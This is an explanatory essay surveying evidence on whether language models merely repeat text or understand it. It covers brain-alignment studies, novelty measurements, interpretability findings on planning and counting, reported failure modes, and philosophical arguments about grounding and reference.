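A model might match the brain for reasons unrelated to prediction. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, tested how well 97 ways of representing words, taken from various language programs, predicted the brain activity of five people listening to podcasts. The more useful a representation was for next-word prediction, the better it tended to match the brain, with a correlation of 0.847. But the correlation was 0.864 for usefulness across many language tasks, and 0.780 for usefulness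 in reproducing the inner workings of a program that translates English into German. None of the listeners spoke fluent German, so a high correlation with a task doesn't show that the brain performs that task.

Antonello and Huth think that any program that gets good at a demanding language task has to pick up grammar, topic, word meaning and much else, and that the brain also tracks these things. Evidence from GPT-2's layers supports their view. Later layers are better at next-word prediction, but the match with the brain peaked 60% to 80% of the way through the network and then fell sharply. In the smallest version, the last of the twelve layers explained no brain activity beyond what the ninth already had. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) also found that the best layer for predicting words wasn't the best one for predicting brain activity.

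Those who think the brain works by prediction can reply that it predicts meanings further ahead as well as the next word. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, proposed something like this after studying 304 people who listened to short stories. Antonello and Huth find the idea plausible, but want its supporters to say what result would count against it.

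Goldstein's evidence from brain activity before each word now looks weak too. Neighbouring words carry information about each other, so a statistical program can work backwards from "Holmes" to "Sherlock". *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis using the sound of the speech in place of the brain recordings. The supposed signs of prediction still appeared, even with Goldstein's own podcast, although a sound recording can't predict anything. Schönmann and colleagues accept that people predict language, but doubt that this method can show it.

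Schrimpf's results had a different problem. Brain activity changes slowly, so a recording at one moment looks much like the recording a second or two later. If researchers shuffle these moments before dividing them into a set for fitting and a set for testing, the test becomes like estimating the temperature at noon from the temperatures at 11:59 and 12:01. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* reanalysed all three sets of recordings without shuffling. Models that were better at predicting the next word no longer reliably matched the brain better. Simple features such as a word's position and the rate at which words arrived, together with fixed word meanings that ignored context, accounted for over 80% of what the large GPT-2 had explained. Samuel Nastase, one of Goldstein's co-authors, described the same error in his comments on an earlier version of the reanalysis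 (*Open reviews*, 2025).

Some newer evidence supports a closer link. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to match brain activity poorly while still predicting text well. The models became worse at tests of grammar and meaning, which suggests that whatever they had shared with the brain was useful. But Antonello and Huth would also expect a model to lose general knowledge of language if researchers removed what it shares with the brain. The result counts against the idea that next-word prediction is the common factor, since the models kept that ability.

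### Thinking without language

Even a perfect match would have covered only part of the brain. Schrimpf and colleagues' recordings came from the language network, a set of areas, mostly on the left side, that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. Evelina Fedorenko, a senior author on that study, argued with Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson in 2024 that people use language mainly to communicate, not to think. Much of their evidence comes from people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to produce or understand language, usually after a stroke.

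Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three such men in 2005. The men had trouble with sentences whose meaning depends on word order, such as "The man chased the lion". Yet they could do subtractions, where the order of the numbers matters, and work out sums with brackets. Other people with severe aphasia can play chess or work out what somebody else mistakenly believes. Likewise, brain scans of healthy people show little activity in the language network while they do arithmetic or solve logic puzzles.

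These few clear cases are enough to show that adults can reason without much working language. Many patients with severe aphasia do have trouble reasoning, but that may be because their strokes often damage neighbouring areas too. The cases don't show that anyone could learn arithmetic without language, because the three men had gone to school and learned to calculate before their injuries.

In 1968 the neurologist Norman Geschwind and two colleagues described what seems to be the reverse case. Carbon monoxide poisoning had left a young woman with severe brain damage. Afterwards she never spoke spontaneously and gave no sign of understanding speech. But she repeated what people said to her, and if somebody began a familiar phrase, she would often finish it. When asked "Is this a rose?", she might answer, "Roses are red, violets are blue, sugar is sweet and so are you." She even learned the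 words of songs released after her injury. After she died, Geschwind and his colleagues found that her main speech areas and the connections between them had largely survived, but the surrounding damage had cut them off from much of the rest of the brain.

As far as anyone could tell, she parroted in both the ability sense and the intent sense. Her answer about the rose resembles GPT-2's response when Kelsey Piper asked it about the president in 1880, since both continued the words instead of answering the question. She resembles a current chatbot much less, because a chatbot can say whether a flower in a description is a rose, give its reasons, and change its answer if the user adds that the stem has no thorns.

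### If only the language system is alike

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) still calls language models the best available models of the brain's language network, but adds that this network "is not the whole mind". If the likeness is limited to that network, people can fairly say that they do something similar to a language model when they find the next word of a sentence or understand someone else's, but not when they work out whether the sentence is true.

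The language network is also different from fast thinking. The fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of the kitchen got his hunch from the heat and the quiet, and he used language only when he shouted the order. Slow thinking often uses a lot of language, as when someone talks themselves through a tax form. So evidence that the language network resembles a language model wouldn't show that fast thinking does.

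A language model may be able to do things that the brain's language network does not. A brain can leave arithmetic to other areas, but a model that has to predict the end of "38 × 7 =" must use its one network. Chandra Sripada, a psychiatrist and philosopher at the University of Michigan, thinks that training on next-word prediction has given language models something like the division between fast and slow thinking. Sripada had assumed that evolution more or less hard-wired this division into people, and was shocked to find a version of it in a program that had only learned to predict text.

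## What language models do beyond repeating text

Researchers can test whether a language model repeats its training text by searching that text for the model's sentences. Most companies keep their training text secret, so researchers usually study open models. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, used Pythia, a family of base models trained on a public collection of 334 billion tokens. They had the largest model write 500 documents without a prompt, then checked which runs of tokens already existed in the training text. For comparison, they ran the same check on Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the collection closed.

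| Length of run | New in the model's text | New in people's text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The model repeated ten-token runs more than three times as often as people did, but 93% of its runs were new. Many of the repeated passages were software licences and standard lines of code, which people also paste in. The model copied more when sampling was less random, and at a temperature of 0.5, only 71% of its ten-token runs were new.

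Larger Pythia models repeated more of their training text than smaller ones, but depended less on the short-range word statistics that Hanson calls low order correlations. Jacobs and Grobol compared the models' predictions with a count of which words follow the previous four. The correlation was 0.57 for the smallest model, 0.44 for a model forty times its size, and 0.18 for people's guesses.

The result also depends on which human text one uses. Web pages share quotations and boilerplate. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026) reports that 2.7% of the 13-token sequences in ordinary pages also appeared in a sample of two million other pages. The figure was 0.42% for text generated by a language model trained on the same kind of pages.

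Language models' writing overlaps more with existing web text than professional writers' does. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) devised a Creativity Index, which is higher when less of a text can be assembled from pieces of 900 million web documents. For each match length, they calculate the share of words that lie outside every match at least that long, then add up the shares. If 60% of a passage's words lie outside every match of five or more words, and 80% outside every match of six or more, the sum begins 0.6 + 0.8. Professional authors and historical figures scored 66.2% higher than the models on average. The gap was 31% for poems, 52% for novels and 115% for speeches, and for novels it grew to 102% when close paraphrases counted as matches. Telling ChatGPT to "be bold and creative" made no reliable difference.

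These were published novelists, popular poets and famous orators, so most people's emails would presumably score lower. Human writers also use the stock phrases that models reuse. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) lists some from Google's Gemini models, including "as the sun dipped below the horizon".

Researchers disagree about what post-training does to originality. Lu and colleagues found that training on human ratings lowered the index by 30.1%. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared meanings instead of exact words and found that training on instructions made two families of small models more original. When these models continued a document written by a person, their text was about as close to the training data as new human writing was, but it was closer when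 they started from nothing.

The most recent check, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), tested newer GPT models by giving them the titles and abstracts of published papers and having them write the rest. Some of the originals were probably in the models' training data, but outside the abstracts, the generated and original papers shared almost no 13-word sequences.

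New wording isn't necessarily good. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers judge expressions from stories by people and models. About 91% of the time, the writers did not find expressions in the most unusual quarter creative. GPT-5 wrote that someone "said the morning blessings in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The wording is new, but a writer judged that it didn't fit the passage. A student who rewrites an encyclopedia entry with a thesaurus would also do well on most overlap measures. These measures can show that a model doesn't copy most of its text, but not whether it can use what it writes.

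### Languages nobody speaks

A harder test is to ask for text that familiar patterns would get wrong. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to models without giving any example sentences. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a base version of Llama, and Qwen with its written-out thinking switched on and off. They counted the two Qwen settings as separate models, and each of the five models attempted each of seven tasks 50 times.

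Some tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw". One prompt listed the pairs but asked for a story in ordinary English. Another presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models only echoed the letters in a prompt, the rare pairs should have been about equally common in both stories.

The hardest task was to translate sentences into a code of numbers and punctuation marks by applying about 17 rules at once. The correct answer shared no characters with the prompt, so copying couldn't help. The table's first two columns give the typical share of rare pairs in the stories, and the last gives the typical similarity to the correct translation, where 1 is a perfect match.

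| Model | Pairs only listed | Pairs as a language | Number code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 57% | 0.06 |
| Qwen, thinking on | 2% | 63% | 0.65 |
| Qwen, thinking off | 4% | 40% | 0.06 at most |
| OLMo | 0.6% | 71% | 0 |
| Llama (base model) | 0% | 0.04% | 0 |

(For GPT-4o, OLMo and Qwen with thinking on, the story figures leave out stray English that the researchers removed.)

In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb to every main verb. When the prompt emphasized that the two verbs must be unrelated, all five models chose verbs that were further apart in meaning. An easier task was to translate between two invented systems. The ending -qw marked the past in the first system and the future in the second, so a model that copied the endings would get the tenses wrong. All five models did better than random strings of letters. A model could also do this by copying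 parts of the prompt, so the number code is more convincing evidence. Qwen with thinking on occasionally matched an answer key exactly.

Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight collections of training text for 19 phrases from their tasks and answers. They found only one of the phrases, and it appeared in unrelated passages. They conclude that at least some model output depends on abstraction, meaning an internal representation of a rule that isn't tied to particular wording. They call this an existence proof and say it isn't evidence of human-equivalent understanding, or even of reasoning.

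That conclusion seems right, but it refutes an extreme view, that surface patterns explain everything a model writes. The results don't bear on Bender's claim that a model has no intention to communicate. But following a new rule from a description alone is transfer, which a speaker who is parroting in the ability sense can't do. Llama, the only base model of the five, had weak results. This may be because post-training lets a model use its abstractions reliably, or because Llama is a weaker model. The five models differ in too many ways to tell which.

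### "Rabbit" before the line begins

Block's imaginary machine would pass any test based on output alone, which is a good reason to look inside real models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. They separated its internal activity into features, patterns that each tend to appear with one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a rhyming sound. They traced which features strengthened which others, then checked the result by turning features up or down in the model itself.

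Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, it answered "Sacramento", so it must have been using the state as an intermediate step, not only recalling a memorised sentence. They also found a shortcut working alongside this two-step route. Anthropic also reports that the model uses some of the same features in different languages, and that the proportion shared between languages is more than twice that in a smaller model. These shared features are abstractions in the sense above, because they don't depend on the wording or even the language.

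The best-known finding concerns a rhyming couplet. The researchers supplied the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written most of the second line with no ending in mind and looked for a rhyme when it got there. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find something like that, but the features showed a different order:

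1. At "grab it", features for the rhyming sound become active.
2. At the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, these activate features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. The model writes the line one token at a time, and the planned word influences what it writes on the way.
4. When the last word is due, the planned-word features raise the probability of "rabbit".

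To test this, the researchers turned down the features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break and turned up a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This changed the probabilities for the last word. Doing the same at any other token had no effect, so the plan seems to form at the line break.

In this couplet, the model looked beyond the next word to plan a rhyme. It is still a next-token predictor, though that phrase wrongly suggests a program that never plans ahead.

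How often models plan is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either their tools missed the planned words in the rest or the model didn't always plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for a simpler kind of planning in five open Qwen models. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an", and the right choice depends on the word after it, "accountant". In the largest model, features for "accountant" were already active and raised the probability of "an". The smallest models nearly always wrote "a", which is more common in English. Turning the features off made the successful models less likely to write "an", and turning them up helped the models that had failed.

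When writing couplets, the larger Qwen models rhymed more than half the time but rarely shaped the line to lead up to the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) found some rhyme planning even in the smallest models it tested, and more in larger and instruction-trained ones. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), only the largest Qwen and Llama models showed signs of a plan at the line break.

Researchers disagree partly about what counts as planning. Some say a model is planning if they can read a future word from its internal activity. Hanna and Ameisen object that one could also read future numbers from a program that just prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which does no planning. They also require the future word to affect the words that come before it. By that standard, the carrot couplet is better evidence of planning than most of the evidence that followed.

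### Counting characters without seeing them

Old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed width. A model trained on them has to predict where each line will break. A person writing by hand can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only a number for each token, which doesn't indicate how many characters the token has.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has learned the length of each token, and it adds these lengths to keep a running count of the characters since the last line break. It compares this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left, then compares that room with the length of the likely next word. If the lines are 40 characters wide and the current one has 34, "and" will fit but "parliament"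 won't, so the model breaks the line before "parliament". The researchers tested this account by changing the count and the other quantities inside the model.

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small model as it learned the same task. Removing the model's internal character count made no difference early in training, but made its line breaks worse once the count had formed. Some models learn this better than others, and *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that size alone doesn't determine which.

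A store of remembered phrases couldn't place the line breaks correctly, because the right place for each break depends on the width of the page and on everything written since the last one. But placing them correctly isn't evidence that the model understands the court ruling, since a mechanical typewriter also tracks its carriage and rings a bell near the margin, whatever the typist is writing.

### When the likely answer wins

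Some evidence points the other way. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued that training on next-token prediction should affect a model's performance even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. One of their tests was rot-13, a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "door" becomes "qbbe". Decoding means moving the letters back, which works the same way whether the message is an ordinary sentence or a very odd one. But GPT-4's answers were biased towards what people usually write. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

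McCoy's group repeated the tests in 2024 with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate and needed fewer written steps when the answer was a likely one.

The same tendency appears in several of the studies above. Some of Hanna and Ameisen's smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". Zimmerman and colleagues found that their models did worst when the correct answer looked least like English, and connected this with McCoy's findings.

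Even so, GPT-4 decoded 13% of the unlikely messages, which it can't have done by guessing probable sentences. It probably had an unreliable method of decoding, which its bias toward probable sentences could override. *Embers of Autoregression* makes a similar point near the end, that it is remarkable for a statistical predictor of the next word to decode rot-13 at all.

### Defining a rhyme and writing one

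GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme, then agreed that the word didn't rhyme.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. The published failure rate for deciding whether something was an example is 55%, but that figure is doubled so that guessing would score 100%. The models gave the wrong answer about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

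This looks like parroting in the ability sense, and it is the most direct evidence of such parroting in models. A model that can recite a definition but can't apply it resembles the physics students who could recite Newton's third law but still thought the truck pushed harder.

The resemblance is a problem for Mancoridis and colleagues, however, because their argument assumes that a person who can define a concept clearly can also use it, so that only a machine would fail in this way. The physics students are a counterexample. Mancoridis and colleagues consider whether the tasks are too hard for people, but they respond with examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, rather than by testing a group of people. Some of the mistakes may also be disagreements. One set of questions asked whether Reddit posts by people wondering if they had overreacted showed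 particular biases, and experts supplied the correct answers.

Their tests of consistency avoid some of these problems, because they compare a model with itself. Each model wrote either an example or a non-example of a concept, and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, a small reasoning model, did so less than 2% of the time. In a second test, models made up questions, answered them and marked the answers. About 33% of o3-mini's marks were wrong, compared with 23% of GPT-4o's. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers, but then disagreed with its own answer.

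Given these results, it is risky to assume that a model can use a concept just because it explains it well. People also overestimate how well they understand how a zip works, but they tend to realize this when they try to explain it. A model's explanation may be perfect, so it wouldn't reveal the gap. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about models from late 2026.

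### A theorem nobody could have copied

Matrices are grids of numbers, and computers multiply them constantly, including whenever a language model runs. The method taught in schools takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two *n*-by-*n* grids. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids with seven multiplications instead of eight, and by applying it repeatedly to larger grids he lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Decades of further work brought it down to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

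Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) that an OpenAI model proved that month that the exponent is exactly 9/4. According to Maier, OpenAI had published a method that reaches this exponent in October, and outside researchers have since proved again that it works. OpenAI's November paper added a proof that no method can do better and formalised the exponent in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. For two grids of 1,000 by 1,000, *n*³ is a billion and *n*^2.25 is about 5.6 million, but these formulas leave out constant factors that can make such methods useless in practice.

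The model can't have copied the proof, because none existed yet. Its training text would also have suggested a different result, since a mathematician finishing the sentence "The exponent of matrix multiplication is probably" would most likely have written "2". That answer was wrong, and the model proved a different one. By contrast, GPT-4 in 2023 often gave the likely answer when decoding a cipher, even when it was wrong.

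Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the parrot paper), warns against reading too much into performances like this. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview in which she discusses recent AI-assisted mathematics and Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof, stopping when he saw small movements by his questioners. He failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Such cues can't explain the matrix proof, because nobody knew the answer.

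We can't tell from the proof how the model found it. The model might have had a new idea, combined known techniques in a new way, or made an enormous number of attempts and kept the one that passed. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and nobody concluded that the computer understood maps. But people devised the argument for that proof, whereas the model in 2026 produced the argument itself.

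On this topic, it is hard to see how the model could be parroting in the ability sense, but the proof is not evidence either way about the intent sense. To learn how the model found the proof, researchers would have to trace its workings, as Lindsey and colleagues did for the couplet. Their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those were far shorter than a proof.

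## How words connect to the world

Critics doubt that the word "coconut" in a language model's output is about anything, because a model trained only on text has never seen, held or eaten a coconut. This objection seems weaker for abstract objects such as the exponent of matrix multiplication. Nobody has seen or touched that exponent, so a model that proves a theorem about it has no obvious disadvantage compared with a human mathematician.

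Grounding is whatever connects words to the things they are about. One such connection is sensory contact, which a person has with a coconut by seeing or holding it. Another is reference, the relation between a word and what it picks out, such as "Paris" and the city. People often have one without the other. Someone may have eaten cardamom buns all their life without knowing the word "cardamom". And *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that people can talk about enriched uranium, though most have never been near it.

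### An octopus on the line

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known argument against learning meaning from text. In their thought experiment, two English-speaking castaways on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting how each castaway will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of them itself.

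Small talk goes well. When the castaway sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with vague praise. Then a bear attacks, and the castaway asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. The argument behind the story runs roughly as follows:

1. The octopus receives only form, meaning the signals themselves, and never the things they describe.
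2. Meaning connects form to something outside language. (Bender and Koller define it as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate.)
3. Nobody can learn that connection from form alone.
4. A language model trained only on text is in the octopus's position, so it hasn't learned meaning either.

Critics of the first step say that the messages carry traces of the castaways' world. If people mention red near orange more often than near green, their text preserves something about the colours. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 some colour names with the numerical codes that computers use for them, and it then did well at producing codes for names it hadn't been shown. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests that if models refer to things at all, they do so because people's own references to things have left traces like these in language. Bender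 could answer that a chart of how colours relate isn't a connection to any colour, since the distances between the colours would stay the same if every code were replaced with its opposite.

The second step leaves out the part of meaning that consists of relations between words, such as the inferences Brandom emphasises. A model can learn these relations from text. But nearly all philosophers think meaning also requires reference, so this objection only narrows the argument.

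A learner's prior knowledge partly determines whether it could learn the connection from form alone, which the third step rules out. The octopus has been hungry and has fled from predators, so with enough messages it might guess which signals concern food or danger. A text-only model has no such experience to relate to its text. But it has far more text than two castaways could send, and today's chatbots have also had post-training. The fourth step's comparison is therefore loose, because the octopus and the model each have advantages the other lacks.

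In Bender and Koller's story, the octopus was supposed to be exposed when it couldn't give useful advice about a bear attack. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models now often give plausible answers to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult, so they retell the story with an octopus that may never be caught. Bender and Koller could fairly say that their octopus overheard only two people, while a chatbot's training text contains plenty of advice about bears. But they would then have to accept that enough linguistic form can produce useful advice about things the adviser has never encountered. If the octopus doesn't fail, the argument rests on the intuition that its messages mean nothing, and philosophers had found reasons to distrust such intuitions decades earlier.

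### Elms, arthritis and a confused logic student

Hilary Putnam admitted in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. If someone like him points at an elm and says "That's a beech," he is wrong, which is possible only if "beech" means beeches even when he says it. Putnam explained this by a division of labour in which some people can tell the trees apart and everyone else uses the words for the same trees those experts do.

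In 1979, Tyler Burge added the case of a man who has had arthritis for years and tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts that he was mistaken. So he had a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about an ailment he had defined himself. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community where "arthritis" also covers pains in the thigh, so that his sentence could be true. Nothing inside the man has changed, so the difference must come from how other people use the word.

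Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a language model can borrow reference in this way. They describe a student, Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that he proved arithmetic incomplete. In fact, Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though the only thing he believes about "Peano" is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same words in the sand, however, the words would not refer to anyone.

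Luke has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel, so knowledge and experience of Peano can't be what separates Luke from the ants. Mandelkern and Linzen think the difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A language model might have learned the name from the same sentence Luke did. If the model belongs to that community too, its word "Peano" refers to Peano even though it has no experience of him. They say the central question is whether the model belongs, and they don't claim to have settled it.

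Critics say the model lacks an intention that Luke has. He means, at least implicitly, to use the name as other people do, and the philosopher Gary Ostertag doubts that models intend this. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that we shouldn't demand more of a model than of a small child, who refers to things without thinking about speech communities. That is a fair warning, but a child clearly wants to tell people things, and people disagree about whether a model does.

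Deference raises a similar difficulty. Burge's patient defers to his doctor because doctors know about arthritis. A chatbot that gives in to any user who sounds confident isn't deferring to experts, even when it happens to get the definition right.

A word can also refer to something even if whatever produced it does not. The names in a photocopied letter refer to people because a person wrote the letter, not because of anything the photocopier did. Some of a model's words may refer in the same way. But if a user describes a new species of beetle, and the model invents a name for it and uses the name in a report, the model can't have copied the name's reference from an earlier writer, because no earlier writer used it. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that models' words can refer even if the models aren't members of our speech community.

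Mandelkern and Linzen end by imagining Izzy, a person kept from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, whose only contact with the world is a screen of text that he can answer. He learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably say that his words refer to things outside. But Izzy is human, and readers assume that he wants to get out. The case makes it plausible that text can be enough contact with the world for someone with a mind like ours, but it doesn't settle whether text is enough for a program.

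### Knowing scarlet without seeing it

People born blind learn about colour without ever seeing it, though John Locke thought they could learn very little. *Aligning sensations* quotes his story of a studious blind man who boasted that he finally understood what "scarlet" meant, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet.

In 2021 the neuroscientist Marina Bedny, Judy Kim and colleagues asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults for the colours of familiar things, then how likely two things of the same kind were to match. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow. But they judged, as sighted people did, that two bananas are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar reasons. These results are closer to the reverse of the traditional view, which Bedny describes in a National Eye Institute release (2021) as allowing that a blind person could learn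 that marigolds are yellow but not understand colour in any depth.

The researchers also described unfamiliar objects from an imaginary island. Barratt reports for the British Psychological Society that blind participants' inferences about these objects closely resembled those of sighted people. Nobody could have told the blind participants the objects' colours beforehand, so they were applying what they had learned to new cases.

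Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, gave a similar task to 19 adults blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and a version of GPT-4 that took only text. The task was to estimate how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book, which is colourful for a reason, and an instruction manual, which needn't be. (Bender's objection that comparing people with programs is dehumanizing has particular force here. The comparison is only about what can be learned from language.)

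All three gave more colours to objects like the fairy tale book. The table shows how closely their answers agreed, where 1 means that two sets of answers put the objects in the same order. The second column covers only the difference within each pair.

| | All 60 objects | Differences within the 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted and other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind and sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
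| GPT-4 and blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 and sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |

GPT-4's differences within pairs matched blind people's more closely than sighted people's, though with only 30 pairs some of the gap could be due to chance. Sighted people can remember particular books, while blind people seem to reason from what an object is for. One blind person said that fairy tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. Another thought a manual would need a single colour so that people could find it among other booklets. GPT-4 began its answer about manuals as a sighted person might, with "Most I've seen", although it had never seen one.

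Blind people can learn only so much this way. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In another, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people who became blind early also feel that red is heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

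These studies refute Locke's claim about colour words, but they don't show that language alone would be enough. Blind adults have turned the pages of books, tasted fruit candies and wanted to find a particular booklet. They also learned about colour in conversation, where they could ask why anyone would paint a bus yellow. The GPT-4 results come closer to a test of text alone, but Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether the model had worked out why objects are colourful or was drawing on an enormous number of descriptions.

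### Can training tie a model to the world?

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. The dictionary defines each unfamiliar symbol with more unfamiliar symbols and never connects any of them to things in the world. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Language models calculate with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so Coelho Mollo and Millière call the modern version the vector grounding problem. The problem is whether those numbers can be about anything without a person to interpret them.

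They answer that an internal state of a model refers to something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of other people, as most people's thoughts about uranium do. It must also have the job of carrying that information. They take the idea of a job from biology. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts, so pumping is its job.

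Post-training can give a model's internal states a job of this kind. Suppose human raters prefer answers that name Canberra, not Sydney, as the capital of Australia. Training then strengthens whatever inside the model leads to "Canberra", and that answer is better because of a fact about Australia. The model can still get it wrong, just as a heart can fail to pump. However, raters reward what they believe to be true, so training also strengthens their shared mistakes, and in those cases the internal state may track the raters' opinion instead of the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict the argument to subjects where factual accuracy was a real aim of the training.

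"Human Reasoning and Token Prediction" argues tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough to connect words to the world. Its main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers found a record of the board inside the model. When they changed a disc in that record from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. But lists of Othello moves are much more orderly than texts about elections or rainstorms, because the game has fixed rules and the moves determine the whole position.

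Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the right kind of grounding to ask about but considers the problem unsolved. A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 post on the Brains Blog objected that a thermometer tracks temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that, because they claim only that a model's states can be about things, not that the model understands them.

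In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that models avoid the grounding problem without solving it. People who wrote "snow is white" had seen snow, or had learned about it from others who had, and could be asked to defend the statement. The model finds patterns in what they wrote. On this view, it learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, but not that Paris is. Its words refer to things only because people had already connected those words to the world.

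But a word's connection to the world can be inherited and still be one's own, just as an inherited house is. Most people learned the word "uranium" from others. A stronger argument for Floridi and colleagues' view is that people borrow only some of their words. Someone who has never seen uranium has handled other metals, whereas a text-only model borrows every word. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that this difference is substantial. Both sides accept that a text-only model is connected to the world through people, but they disagree about whether that connection can be the model's own.

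### Cameras, tools and robot arms

Many current models also take images, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think that images and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model could learn which pictures go with the word "dog" and still track only patterns in pixels. Floridi and colleagues add that people make photographs too, so photographs give the model more material borrowed from people. They cite a 2024 study which found that models trained on images differed from people in identifying what one can do with an object.

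A text-only model asked whether it is raining in Oslo can only guess from old text. If it has a tool that queries a weather station, today's rain affects its answer. No person described the rain first, although Floridi and colleagues count the station's reading as more content for people to interpret. Similarly, when a model runs a program and reads the error message, that message depends on what the program did, not on what anybody wrote about it.

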